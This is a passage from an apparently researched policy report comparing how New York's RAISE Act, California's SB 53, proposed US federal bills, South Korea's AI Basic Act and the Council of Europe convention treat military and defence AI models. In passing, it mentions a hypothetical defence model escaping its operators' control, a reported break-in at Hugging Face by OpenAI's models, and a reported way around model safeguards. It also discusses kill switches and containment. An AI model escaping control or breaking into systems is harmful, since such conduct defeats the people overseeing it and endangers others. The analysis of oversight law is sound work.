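New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before the federal-activity clause entered SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December after agreeing with legislators to amend it in the new year. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists the Act's exclusions as state agencies and universities engaged in academic research, and does not mention federal activity.

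The clause entered New York's act through a compromise that used much of California's wording. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole act with California's law or veto it, then agreed on the compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill reproduces California's three exclusions from catastrophic risk word for word and in the same order. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

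This history is poor evidence that New York made its own decision about defence. The negotiators wanted the two laws to match, and they adopted California's whole definition, which included the clause. They departed from California on other matters, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the powers of the new regulator.

The same amendment removed two other rules that could have affected defence work. The December version covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Armies are interested in small models that can run on a vehicle or a drone. The law could have applied to a company that made one this way if it had spent enough on training, even without a run of 10^26 operations. The December version also barred companies from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had no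 exception for federal activity, so the ban could have applied to models delivered to the Pentagon.

Hochul's memo on signing the December version stated that if a developer filed an incident report about a frontier model that "an unaffiliated third party" had modified, the report could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. This permission may not have become law. DWT, Cooley and Wiley do not mention it in their summaries of the amended rules on incident reports, and it is not among the four items that IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information, lists as the contents of a report. However, a summary could easily omit such a minor permission, and a developer could admit what it did not know without explicit permission.

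The memo is still useful evidence that the negotiators understood that a company could change someone else's frontier model, that an incident could follow, and that the original developer might know little about it. They chose to let the original developer file an incomplete report. They proposed no duty for the company that had made the change, which is the defence contractor in the first running example. The memo does not mention military customers.

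New York's Department of Financial Services could clarify the federal-activity clause because it has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. No California agency has equivalent power under SB 53, and the yearly review by the state's Department of Technology does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York is the clearest example of another state adopting the clause. Illinois modelled its 2026 law on California's and New York's, as Dougherty reported, so it may well have copied the exclusion along with the other definitions.

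### Whether the Constitution required the clause

The US Constitution did not require California or New York to exclude these risks. Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not directly regulate the federal government or discriminate against it or those who deal with it. But a state can generally apply neutral rules to private companies that supply the government, even if the rules raise the government's costs.

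The closest precedent is *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), which concerned liquor for two air force bases. The bases could buy from out-of-state distillers without paying state tax, and North Dakota feared that some of the liquor would end up in its own market. It required everyone who shipped liquor into the state to report the shipments monthly, and out-of-state distillers to label each bottle bound for the bases as for consumption only there. Some distillers refused to supply the bases or raised their prices in response. The Supreme Court upheld the reporting rule unanimously and the labelling rule by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned in the lead opinion that the rules regulated suppliers, not the government, and that the state's liquor laws as a whole did not treat the military worse than other buyers.

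SB 53 is in one way easier to defend than the labelling rule, because it applies regardless of who the customers are, as the reporting rule did. The labelling rule applied only to liquor bound for federal property. But the lead opinion also relied on the states' special power over liquor under the Twenty-first Amendment, and they have no comparable power over AI. A description of a military model is also more sensitive than a monthly count of bottles, so federal secrecy law could override particular disclosures. Congress could also override the state laws altogether, but neither possibility required the states to redefine catastrophic risk.

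In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law for discriminating against the federal government. Washington State had made it easier for certain workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to claim compensation for illness, but only if they worked there for federal contractors. The federal government therefore faced costs that other employers did not. By the same reasoning, California's law would have been vulnerable if it had required extra reports only from developers that supplied the Pentagon. It instead gave lawful federal activity more favourable treatment.

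The clause also fits poorly with the constitutional rule. It does not mention federal agencies that train their own models, which the rule protects most strongly, but it relieves private companies of assessments that a state could probably have required. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's potential national-security implications.

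A constitutional worry would have been more reasonable for the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025, because it banned deploying unreasonably risky models. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not apply its ban on private detention centres to companies that held immigrants for the federal government, because doing so would have given the state a veto over how a federal agency did its work. A ban on delivering a model to the Pentagon could have had the same effect. New York removed the deployment ban in the same amendment that introduced the federal-activity clause, leaving mostly disclosure and reporting duties.

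## US federal proposals of 2026

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models. The most detailed bill before it is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July 2026. No clause in the bill mentions military, defence or intelligence use. Like California's SB 53, it excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that secretly delivered a new frontier model to the armed forces would still have to send a report on it to the Department of Commerce.

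### Three bills and their progress

| Bill | Whom it covers | Main duties | Who would be in charge | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers, with a separate category for large ones | Transparency, incident reports, independent verification, protection for whistleblowers | Department of Commerce | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers set by revenue and spending | Transparency and incident reports; audits and outside assessment for larger developers | Department of Commerce | Introduced 23 July 2026 and sent to two committees |
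| American AI Security Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Full access for government testers before release | National Security Agency (NSA) | Introduced 18 September 2026 |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft, for comment before a bill is introduced. Besides imposing the duties in the table, it would have banned state laws about AI development for three years, a proposal that had already brought Trahan significant criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, a permanent legal basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

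Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists catastrophic risk among the terms defined in the June draft. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, excludes federal activity through its definition of that term, but the June draft may not have done the same, because the sponsors revised their proposal in between. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the Act, credited comments from researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the text, in Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

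By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that members of the new Congress want strict AI regulation but that any bill will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

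Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the NSA would test whether models could be used in cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so this is the only one of the three bills that would give a defence agency the main role. The tests, however, are meant to find out what other people could do with a commercial model. An agency that adapts a model for its own use does not release it, so a review "before release" would probably miss that version.

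Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, but no text had been published by mid-September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The negotiators were also considering whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Such a duty would make the wording on federal customers more important than it is in a disclosure law, because a developer might have to change the defence version of a model, not only describe its risks.

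### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The bill uses one compute threshold and adds duties as a company grows. It counts the revenue and spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous three years.

| Tier | Additional test | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
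| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register; send Commerce summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

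As in California, the federal-activity clause lets developers ignore risks from lawful federal activity wherever a duty depends on catastrophic risk. However, more of the incident reporting still applies. California requires a report on loss of control, or on unauthorised access to a model's weights, only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act doesn't have this condition, so if a defence version of a model escaped its operators' control during an exercise, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was harmed. That duty begins only when the developer learns of the incident, and the bill doesn't require a military customer to inform the developer.

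The clause that comes closest to addressing military customers lets a developer postpone publishing a transparency report if it has delivered the model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security". The postponement lasts until somebody receives the model without those obligations, which may never happen for a purely military model. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, by the time it delivers the model.

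Under the bill, a developer may remove details from a published report to protect national security, but must give the Under Secretary the full version. California's SB 53 only requires the developer to keep that version on file. The bill also lacks SB 53's exception for duties that conflict with a federal contract, so the Pentagon and a supplier could not remove a reporting duty by agreeing to keep a model secret.

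The bill is less careful about secrecy in its rules on access for outside assessors. Very large developers must give their assessors access to unredacted materials, subject to security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The provision does not mention classified information or security clearances, although the provision on yearly audits allows precautions for national security. Existing secrecy law would still stop a developer from showing classified test results to an assessor without clearance. The assessor would then have to record the gap in its report, which would go to the Commerce Department and, after redaction, to the public.

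State attorneys general could also choose to receive incident reports, and the bill has no exception for reports about military models. Commerce would write the rules for sending the reports securely, so it might be able to solve this problem without an amendment.

### The three models under the FRONTIER Act

The contractor in the first example probably falls outside the FRONTIER Act, but less clearly than under California's SB 53. SB 53 refers to the computing power that "the person has used". The FRONTIER Act omits those words and covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. That quantity includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, so an official could argue that the contractor has trained a model above the threshold.

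The narrower reading is more natural because the contractor did not use 10^26 operations to train anything. The broader reading would require a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a large open model to publish a transparency report on it. Under either reading, a contractor with civilian customers would be treated the same way, so this is a case of non-coverage.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would also apply to any version made by fine-tuning the weights, including the contractor's. But it would bind the contractor only if the contractor knew of the order and was acting together with the original developer. A contractor that had downloaded the weights and was working alone could claim that it had no obligation to stop.

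In the second example, the original developer's safety framework must cover the defence version if the company is large enough to need one. The company must also produce a transparency report if it has made a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Commerce would set the detailed criteria. The developer might argue that delivering a version to the US Air Force does not require an assessment, since lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk. That argument would be convincing for a version that summarised maintenance records, but much less so for one trained to stop refusing questions about weapons, because someone who stole that version could use it too.

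A company that trained the defence-only model for the Defense Department would be a frontier developer and would have to give Commerce a confidential report when it delivered the model. Unlike California, the federal government could fine even a small specialist firm up to $1 million a day for failing to provide the report. The duty might not last, because the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation, though not lower it, and an increase of slightly more than a fifth would put this model below the threshold. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms when setting the threshold, although these are usually a reason to lower it.

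The FRONTIER Act would probably not apply to a model that the Defense Department trained itself. The bill covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and models made available or used in such commerce, and it measures a developer's size by revenue, which the department does not have. Congress can bind federal agencies, as it did in the main federal law on hazardous waste. That law expressly subjects them, including the armed forces, to the same rules as private companies, and lets the President exempt a site if this is in the paramount interest of the United States. The FRONTIER Act contains no similar provisions.

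### Emergency orders and military users

The federal-activity clause also limits the emergency power. If US Cyber Command was lawfully planning to attack an enemy's power grid with a model, Commerce could not suspend the model for that reason, since the planned attack would not be a catastrophic risk under the bill. Commerce would have a better case for suspension if the model was likely to escape Cyber Command's control and attack other networks.

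An order could also apply only to particular users or purposes, so Commerce could suspend public use of a model but let the armed forces keep using it. Something similar happened in June 2026 when, according to Mills, Commerce used its export-control powers to require licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after someone reported a way around their safeguards. Anthropic temporarily disabled both models worldwide. Two weeks later, Commerce let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, while the restrictions on Fable stayed in place for four more days.

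The bill would make emergency orders the only way for the President or any federal agency to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Pentagon and the NSA would therefore have to persuade the commerce secretary to act. They could still use their existing powers for other reasons, such as refusing to buy from a supplier they did not trust.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two days before the release of the Great American AI Act. According to Mills, the order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of frontier models and determining which models the order covers. Developers can volunteer their models for a 30-day review, according to Obernolte and Trahan's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial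 Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The order involves security agencies more closely with commercial models. NSA staff help decide what counts as a dangerous cyber capability, and the order provides for trusted partners to get secure early access to models. But the models under review are those that companies submit, and Mills's account of the order describes no requirement for agencies to submit versions they have adapted for their own use. Those versions come under NSPM-11, the memorandum on national security systems that Trump signed three days later.

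A compulsory version of the order's cyber capability test would suit models adapted for defence better than a compute threshold, because it can detect a dangerous change that took very little fine-tuning. But the test is voluntary, and a contractor whose customer wants secrecy has little reason to submit its model.

### If Congress displaces the state laws

Under the US Constitution, Congress can preempt state laws: a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. If Congress preempted state laws on frontier models, the exclusions in California's and New York's laws would largely lose their effect, and the wording of the federal law would determine what developers could leave out.

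The two House texts would displace different amounts of state law. The June draft would have restricted state laws on model development for three years, which DLA Piper concluded could cover all three state frontier laws, including Illinois's. The FRONTIER Act's ban on state laws has no end date but covers only disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive because it falls outside those subjects. That would be important for defence work because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection of its own.

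It is less certain that the ban would displace existing state duties. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A developer would argue that "enforce" suggests the ban includes laws already in force. California could reply that duties dating from January 2026 are not new. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the sponsors say they want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, an aim that supports the developer's reading.

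Preemption would leave the main exclusion for military models almost unchanged, because the federal clause has nearly the same wording as the state clauses. It would give the Commerce Department confidential reports on secret deliveries and the full text of redacted documents. The public would see less, because a developer could postpone a report that California requires it to publish in at least some form.

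The definition of catastrophic risk also creates a gap. The bill bans state disclosure rules about "catastrophic risks", which it defines to exclude risks from lawful federal activity. A state could therefore argue that it may still demand reports on the excluded risks, but it would struggle to do so in practice. A general law on AI risks would be mostly preempted, and a law limited to the excluded risks would apply only to companies that supply the federal government. Courts would probably strike down the narrower law as discrimination, as the Supreme Court did with Washington State's compensation law.

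### What the public debate has covered

The arguments for and against these bills have rarely concerned military models. In a letter to the Senate dated 16 September and published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), signatories including the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen and the veterans' organisation Common Defense demanded binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and the right of states to go further than Congress. They cited national security as a reason to regulate companies but did not mention models that the government itself uses.

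Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models. He made the proposal in response to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Containment rules could cover a defence version of a model while it is on the developer's own computers, but they would not settle who is responsible for it on a military network.

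Other politicians have proposed a larger role for government but have not made clear whether it would cover the government's own models. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 includes federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order companies to slow down or shut off dangerous systems (Rep. Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). The bill would require developers to maintain a shutdown mechanism, which they might be unable to do for a copy running on a classified network they cannot reach.

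In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block risky training. The rules are for AI companies, so they could cover a defence version that a company trains, unless Congress exempted it. They would not obviously bind a government department that trained its own model. A bill that Anthropic had proposed in October would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. If the model belonged to the Pentagon, one cabinet department would have to overrule another, and in practice the President would decide. An effective check on government models would need an examiner outside the executive branch, or at least a duty to inform Congress.

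### How much the drafters intended

The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently considered customers with national-security secrets, because they wrote a special rule for confidential deployments that California's law lacks. That rule still requires the report to Commerce, which is evidence that the drafters did not generally want to exempt military models. The federal-activity clause is weaker evidence of their intentions, because it appears between the same two exclusions as in California's law, and the drafters probably took all three from there.

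The proposal's section on emergency orders lists fine-tuning, merging two models and training a new model on an old one's outputs as ways to modify models after the original training. The ordinary reporting duties do not extend to everyone who makes such changes, and nothing in the text suggests that the drafters had a defence contractor in mind when they set this limit.

It is unclear whether the sponsors would keep the federal-activity clause after hearing objections to its effect on defence models. The safety groups did not raise the issue in their letter, and the bill had not come up for amendment in committee by early September. If the sponsors reintroduce the bill in 2027, they will have to decide on its wording again.

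## South Korea's AI Basic Act: a defence exclusion beside a 10^26 threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, does not apply to AI that serves only defence or national security. For other AI, it puts safety duties on the companies behind some systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. A presidential decree sets the details of both rules, and the government can amend it without a vote in the National Assembly. The exclusion seems to cover models as well as finished products, which avoids the EU's dispute over the words "AI systems". For a contractor that fine-tunes another company's model, it may also matter more than the European and American exclusions usually do.

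### What Article 4(2) excludes

Article 4(2) exempts AI "developed and deployed exclusively for national defense or security purposes", as the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, puts it in *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The exemption applies only if the decree also specifies the AI. Lee joins these two conditions with "or", which would make them separate exclusions and let the government exempt almost anything by decree. The Science Ministry, which administers the Act, describes a single exclusion, with the decree defining which defence and security work counts.

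The exclusion depends on the AI's purpose, not on who owns it. Government agencies can be "AI business operators", the Act's term for those with duties under it. If the Defence Ministry offered the public a chatbot for health advice, the ministry could come under the Act.

The Act defines "AI" as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, and "AI system" more narrowly as something that infers results such as predictions or decisions, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. The Act has no separate duties for models. The ministry uses the broader term, "AI", when it describes the exclusion, while the compute-based duties apply to AI systems. A company is therefore unlikely to owe those duties for the model inside an exempt military product.

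The word "developed" also makes it unclear whether the exclusion covers adapted models. If both development and use must serve only defence, a commercial chatbot that officers use for planning is not exempt, because its developer made it for general use. A fine-tuned version is a harder case, since only the last stage of its training had a military purpose. The ministry's summary refers only to AI "used" solely for defence or security, which would exempt the fine-tuned version. That reading is more sensible, because under the strict one almost no defence product built on a commercial foundation model would be exempt.

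The Korean exclusion also seems to lack the EU's rule that exempts a product only "in so far as" it serves military purposes. If an army and a hospital use the same system, it does not serve defence alone, so the Act covers it. This has little effect on the army, because the Act imposes duties on suppliers, not users.

### Who decides what counts as defence

The main official explanation is the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, announced in November 2025. Article 2 of the draft set out which tasks count as national defence and national security. In December, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted.

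The ministry described a list of tasks but did not name an agency that would designate individual systems, or mention a public register or review of exempt systems. On that description, a supplier has to compare its own product with the list. This resembles the EU's method, in which each provider judges whether its system has an exclusively military purpose, except that the Korean government has defined the purposes in advance.

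A public list of exemptions is more predictable than an undefined term like "national security", but it does not show who relies on them. A contractor that decides its border-surveillance system is exempt does not have to file anything, so the Science Ministry may never learn that the system exists.

If the Defence Ministry had to designate each exempt system, each exemption would have a dated decision and an official responsible for it. A contractor could not exempt its own product, and would find it harder to keep treating the product as exempt if it later sold it to the police. But the official would work for the organisation that wants the system. The 2024 US framework had the same weakness, because each agency granted its own waivers. Publishing a designation could also expose a secret weapon, though the Defence Ministry could inform the Science Ministry in confidence or publish only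 a yearly total of designations.

Legislators could model a defence procedure on one already in the Act. A company unsure whether its product is "high-impact AI", a category for sensitive uses such as health care and hiring, can ask the Science Ministry to decide. The ministry has 30 days and can extend this once by another 30. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that experts advise the ministry, but the government makes the final decision. A defence version would need experts with security clearances.

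### The safety duties and their three conditions

Under Article 32, a company responsible for a sufficiently large system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Science Ministry.

The compute threshold, which follows American practice, is one of three conditions a system must meet. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, Article 24 of the final decree also requires that the system use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. The International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, lists the same three conditions.

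A large model can therefore cross the threshold without being subject to Article 32. A military model that sorts intercepted phone calls could affect the privacy of millions of people, but one that schedules repairs for warships would probably not meet the condition on fundamental rights. Article 32 would then not apply to the repair model even if legislators deleted the defence exclusion.

In September 2025, the government said that no Korean or foreign model yet met the compute threshold but that it expected some to do so soon, The Asia Business Daily reported. Judging by David Sacks's estimate for leading models, some probably do now, but they may not meet the other two conditions.

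Even for covered models, the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $21,000. The Future of Privacy Forum does not list a breach of Article 32 among the grounds for a fine, so the ministry would first have to issue a corrective order and the company would have to disobey it. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human-rights violations. For now, exemption from the fine therefore matters less to a defence supplier than exemption from the ministry's power to inspect its premises and demand its records.

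### The three models

Article 32 counts the total computing power behind a system, whereas California's law counts what the contractor in the first running example has itself used. The total for the contractor's system is above the threshold. The Act's duties also extend to companies that build products on other developers' AI. If the contractor made a comparable product for the police that met the other two conditions, the ministry could argue that the contractor had to assess the product's risks under Article 32. The defence exclusion would remove that duty for an army product.

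A good argument against this reading is that it would make every company that builds on a very large model repeat some of the original developer's work, and the Ministry of Science and ICT wanted to avoid duplication. For high-impact AI, the draft decree treated a company offering a service as having fulfilled its duties once the developer had fulfilled its own. The ministry did not describe an equivalent rule for Article 32. If it applied one there, the contractor would have no separate duty, regardless of its customer, but the developer's assessment might not cover what the fine-tuning had changed.

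The contractor's product could also be high-impact AI, for which the Act requires human oversight and a risk management plan regardless of the amount of computation. The list of high-impact uses includes biometric analysis for criminal investigations, health care and the safe operation of nuclear facilities, but not weapons or military operations. A program that recommends targets would therefore not be on the list even without the exclusion, unless the government added such programs by decree. Diagnostic software used only for soldiers could fall under health care, but the exclusion could exempt it from these requirements if the decree counts military medicine as a defence task.

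In the second example, the original developer remains responsible for its commercial model after making a defence version, and must keep assessing it, because the commercial model still has civilian customers and so does not serve defence alone. The same is true if the Defence Ministry obtains the weights and adapts the model itself. The exclusion lets the developer leave the defence version out of its assessment if that version does only work on the decree's list, whereas a version for hospitals would stay within the developer's duties.

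A foreign developer may also have to appoint a representative in South Korea, for example if its yearly revenue is at least one trillion won. The representative submits the developer's safety results to the ministry. These requirements would still apply to the commercial model if the developer sold a version of it to the Korean army.

The exclusion most clearly benefits a company that trains the defence-only model for the Defence Ministry. The company would owe the Article 32 duties for an equivalent civilian model that met the other two conditions. If the ministry trained the model with its own staff, the Act might not apply even without the exclusion. Shin & Kim describe an AI developer as a person who "develops and provides" AI, and a ministry that keeps a model to itself does not provide it to anyone. A weather agency with its own internal model would be in the same position.

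It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a Korean company that builds such a model for a foreign army. The Act applies to activities inside South Korea, so having a customer abroad does not by itself exempt the company. The exclusion would apply only if the decree's defence tasks include the defence of other countries.

Many defence models will be too small to have Article 32 duties, even without the exclusion. A ministry with 10,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, would need almost a year to train the model in the third example. A ministry with fewer chips or less time would probably build a model below the threshold.

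### What changed in July 2026

The National Assembly passed amendments to the Act in December 2025, and some parts took effect in January 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The amendments took full effect on 21 July 2026. The accompanying decree covers public procurement of AI, support for start-ups and the definition of groups who have difficulty using AI, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). The new articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) concern research institutes and help with the cost of using AI. Neither summary describes a change to the defence exclusion or the compute threshold.

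Nine bills proposing further amendments to the Act reached the Assembly between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), a survey by the news site inews24. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party proposed one of them in response to cyberattacks and other threats from powerful models. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Unless the bill also changes Article 4(2), the state could designate a commercial model while a version made only for the army stayed outside the Act.

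### A separate law for defence

The Ministry of Science and ICT gave almost no reasons for the exclusion when it published the draft decree. It noted that the EU also excludes AI used for purposes such as national security, but this does not show that the ministry had examined how the EU exclusion works for foundation models.

The reported arguments over the Act were mostly about how strictly to regulate companies. Lee's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (2025) described a debate between critics who thought the decree left AI "effectively unregulated" and others who feared for Korean competitiveness. According to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025), the National Human Rights Commission asked the Assembly to be cautious about a proposal to suspend some of the duties on companies. Keeping those duties would not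 have extended them to defence.

By 2026 the government was planning a separate law on defence AI. The National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), the government's main AI policy body, made defence one of 12 strategic areas in its national AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). In September the Defence Ministry set out plans for its own "sovereign AI" and a Defence AI Act (오, 2026, *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*). Six days later the committee promised to support a specialised defence model and the early passage of the Act (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*).

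On 6 November, the committee went further and decided that the government should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws instead of writing new ones, but made an exception for defence and security because the Basic Act excludes them (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026). 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026) likewise describes defence and security as a gap for separate legislation to fill.

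A Defence AI Act would not necessarily restore the missing safety duties. Its sponsors also want the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and a law could do that by funding data centres and simplifying procurement. To replace Article 32 for defence models, the act would have to require someone to assess each model's risks and report the results, preferably to an office that did not order the model.

### Planned from the start?

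The drafters clearly meant to exclude defence, since Article 4(2) names it. They were also better placed than the EU's drafters to see that the exclusion would affect foundation models. When the Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, the text contained both the exclusion and the compute-based duties. The ministry later set out both the scope of the exclusion and the 10^26 threshold in the same draft decree.

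The drafters are less likely to have worked out how the Act would treat adapted models. A subcommittee merged 20 AI bills into one text in November 2024, only a month before the Act passed. Neither the exclusion nor the ministry's summary of it specifies how to treat a commercial model fine-tuned for an army.

The government has since responded to the exclusion by planning a separate law rather than correcting the exclusion itself. The committee adopted this plan more than nine months after the exclusion took effect, whereas the Biden administration ordered its separate rules at the outset.

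## Military exemptions in laws without a compute threshold

The EU's chemicals regulation and the main US environmental statutes cover the military by default and let the government exempt it when necessary. AI laws have rarely taken this approach, even those without a compute threshold. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes defence entirely but puts conditions on its exemption for national security. Canada's lapsed AI bill excluded anything that the country's defence and intelligence chiefs controlled.

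### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, requires states that join to ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention covers a system's whole life, from design to retirement. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists "fine-tuning existing models for specific tasks" among the activities covered. If a contractor fine-tunes a model for a police force, the state must therefore ensure the work complies, however little computation it takes.

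Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it can choose to apply it to its intelligence services. Exempted activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence from the convention without giving states a choice or setting conditions.

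The explanatory report limits the national-security exemption further. Under its guidance, the convention still covers ordinary police work and any use of a multi-purpose system that is unrelated to national security. The report gives no similar guidance for defence. The boundary between the national-security and defence paragraphs therefore matters for a model that analyses intercepted messages for an army. Such a model serves both purposes, so a government could call it a defence model to avoid the conditions on the national-security exemption.

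The conditions in Article 3(2) add little in practice, because they mostly repeat obligations that states already have. The report notes that international law still applies to AI used for defence. But critics can at least cite Article 3(2) when an intelligence service misuses AI, while Article 3(4) contains no comparable text.

The defence exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI convention comes from the organisation's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of its work. The drafters had almost no room to cover defence, so the exclusion is poor evidence that they had considered military AI and decided against regulating it. The statute has no such rule on national security, for which the drafters wrote a narrower exemption.

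It is unclear which governments pressed for either exemption, because the explanatory report attributes the choices to "the Drafters" as a group. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Israel, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations alongside the member states. The negotiators took the EU AI Act into account, and the report applies the national-security exemption "regardless of the type of entities" involved, a phrase almost identical to one in the Act. EU governments may therefore have brought the idea with them, though the similarity does not prove it.

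During the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, ECNL (2023) opposed a blanket exception for national security. It pointed out that existing human-rights treaties already cover security work, and let governments restrict rights for national security only if the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A treaty on AI could have done the same. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) still describes the final version of Article 3(2) as a blanket exemption. That description fits the convention's own duties, since a state doesn't have to apply any of them to national security. ECNL's argument is also hard to answer, because European governments have been bound by the older treaties for decades and still run intelligence services.

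### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

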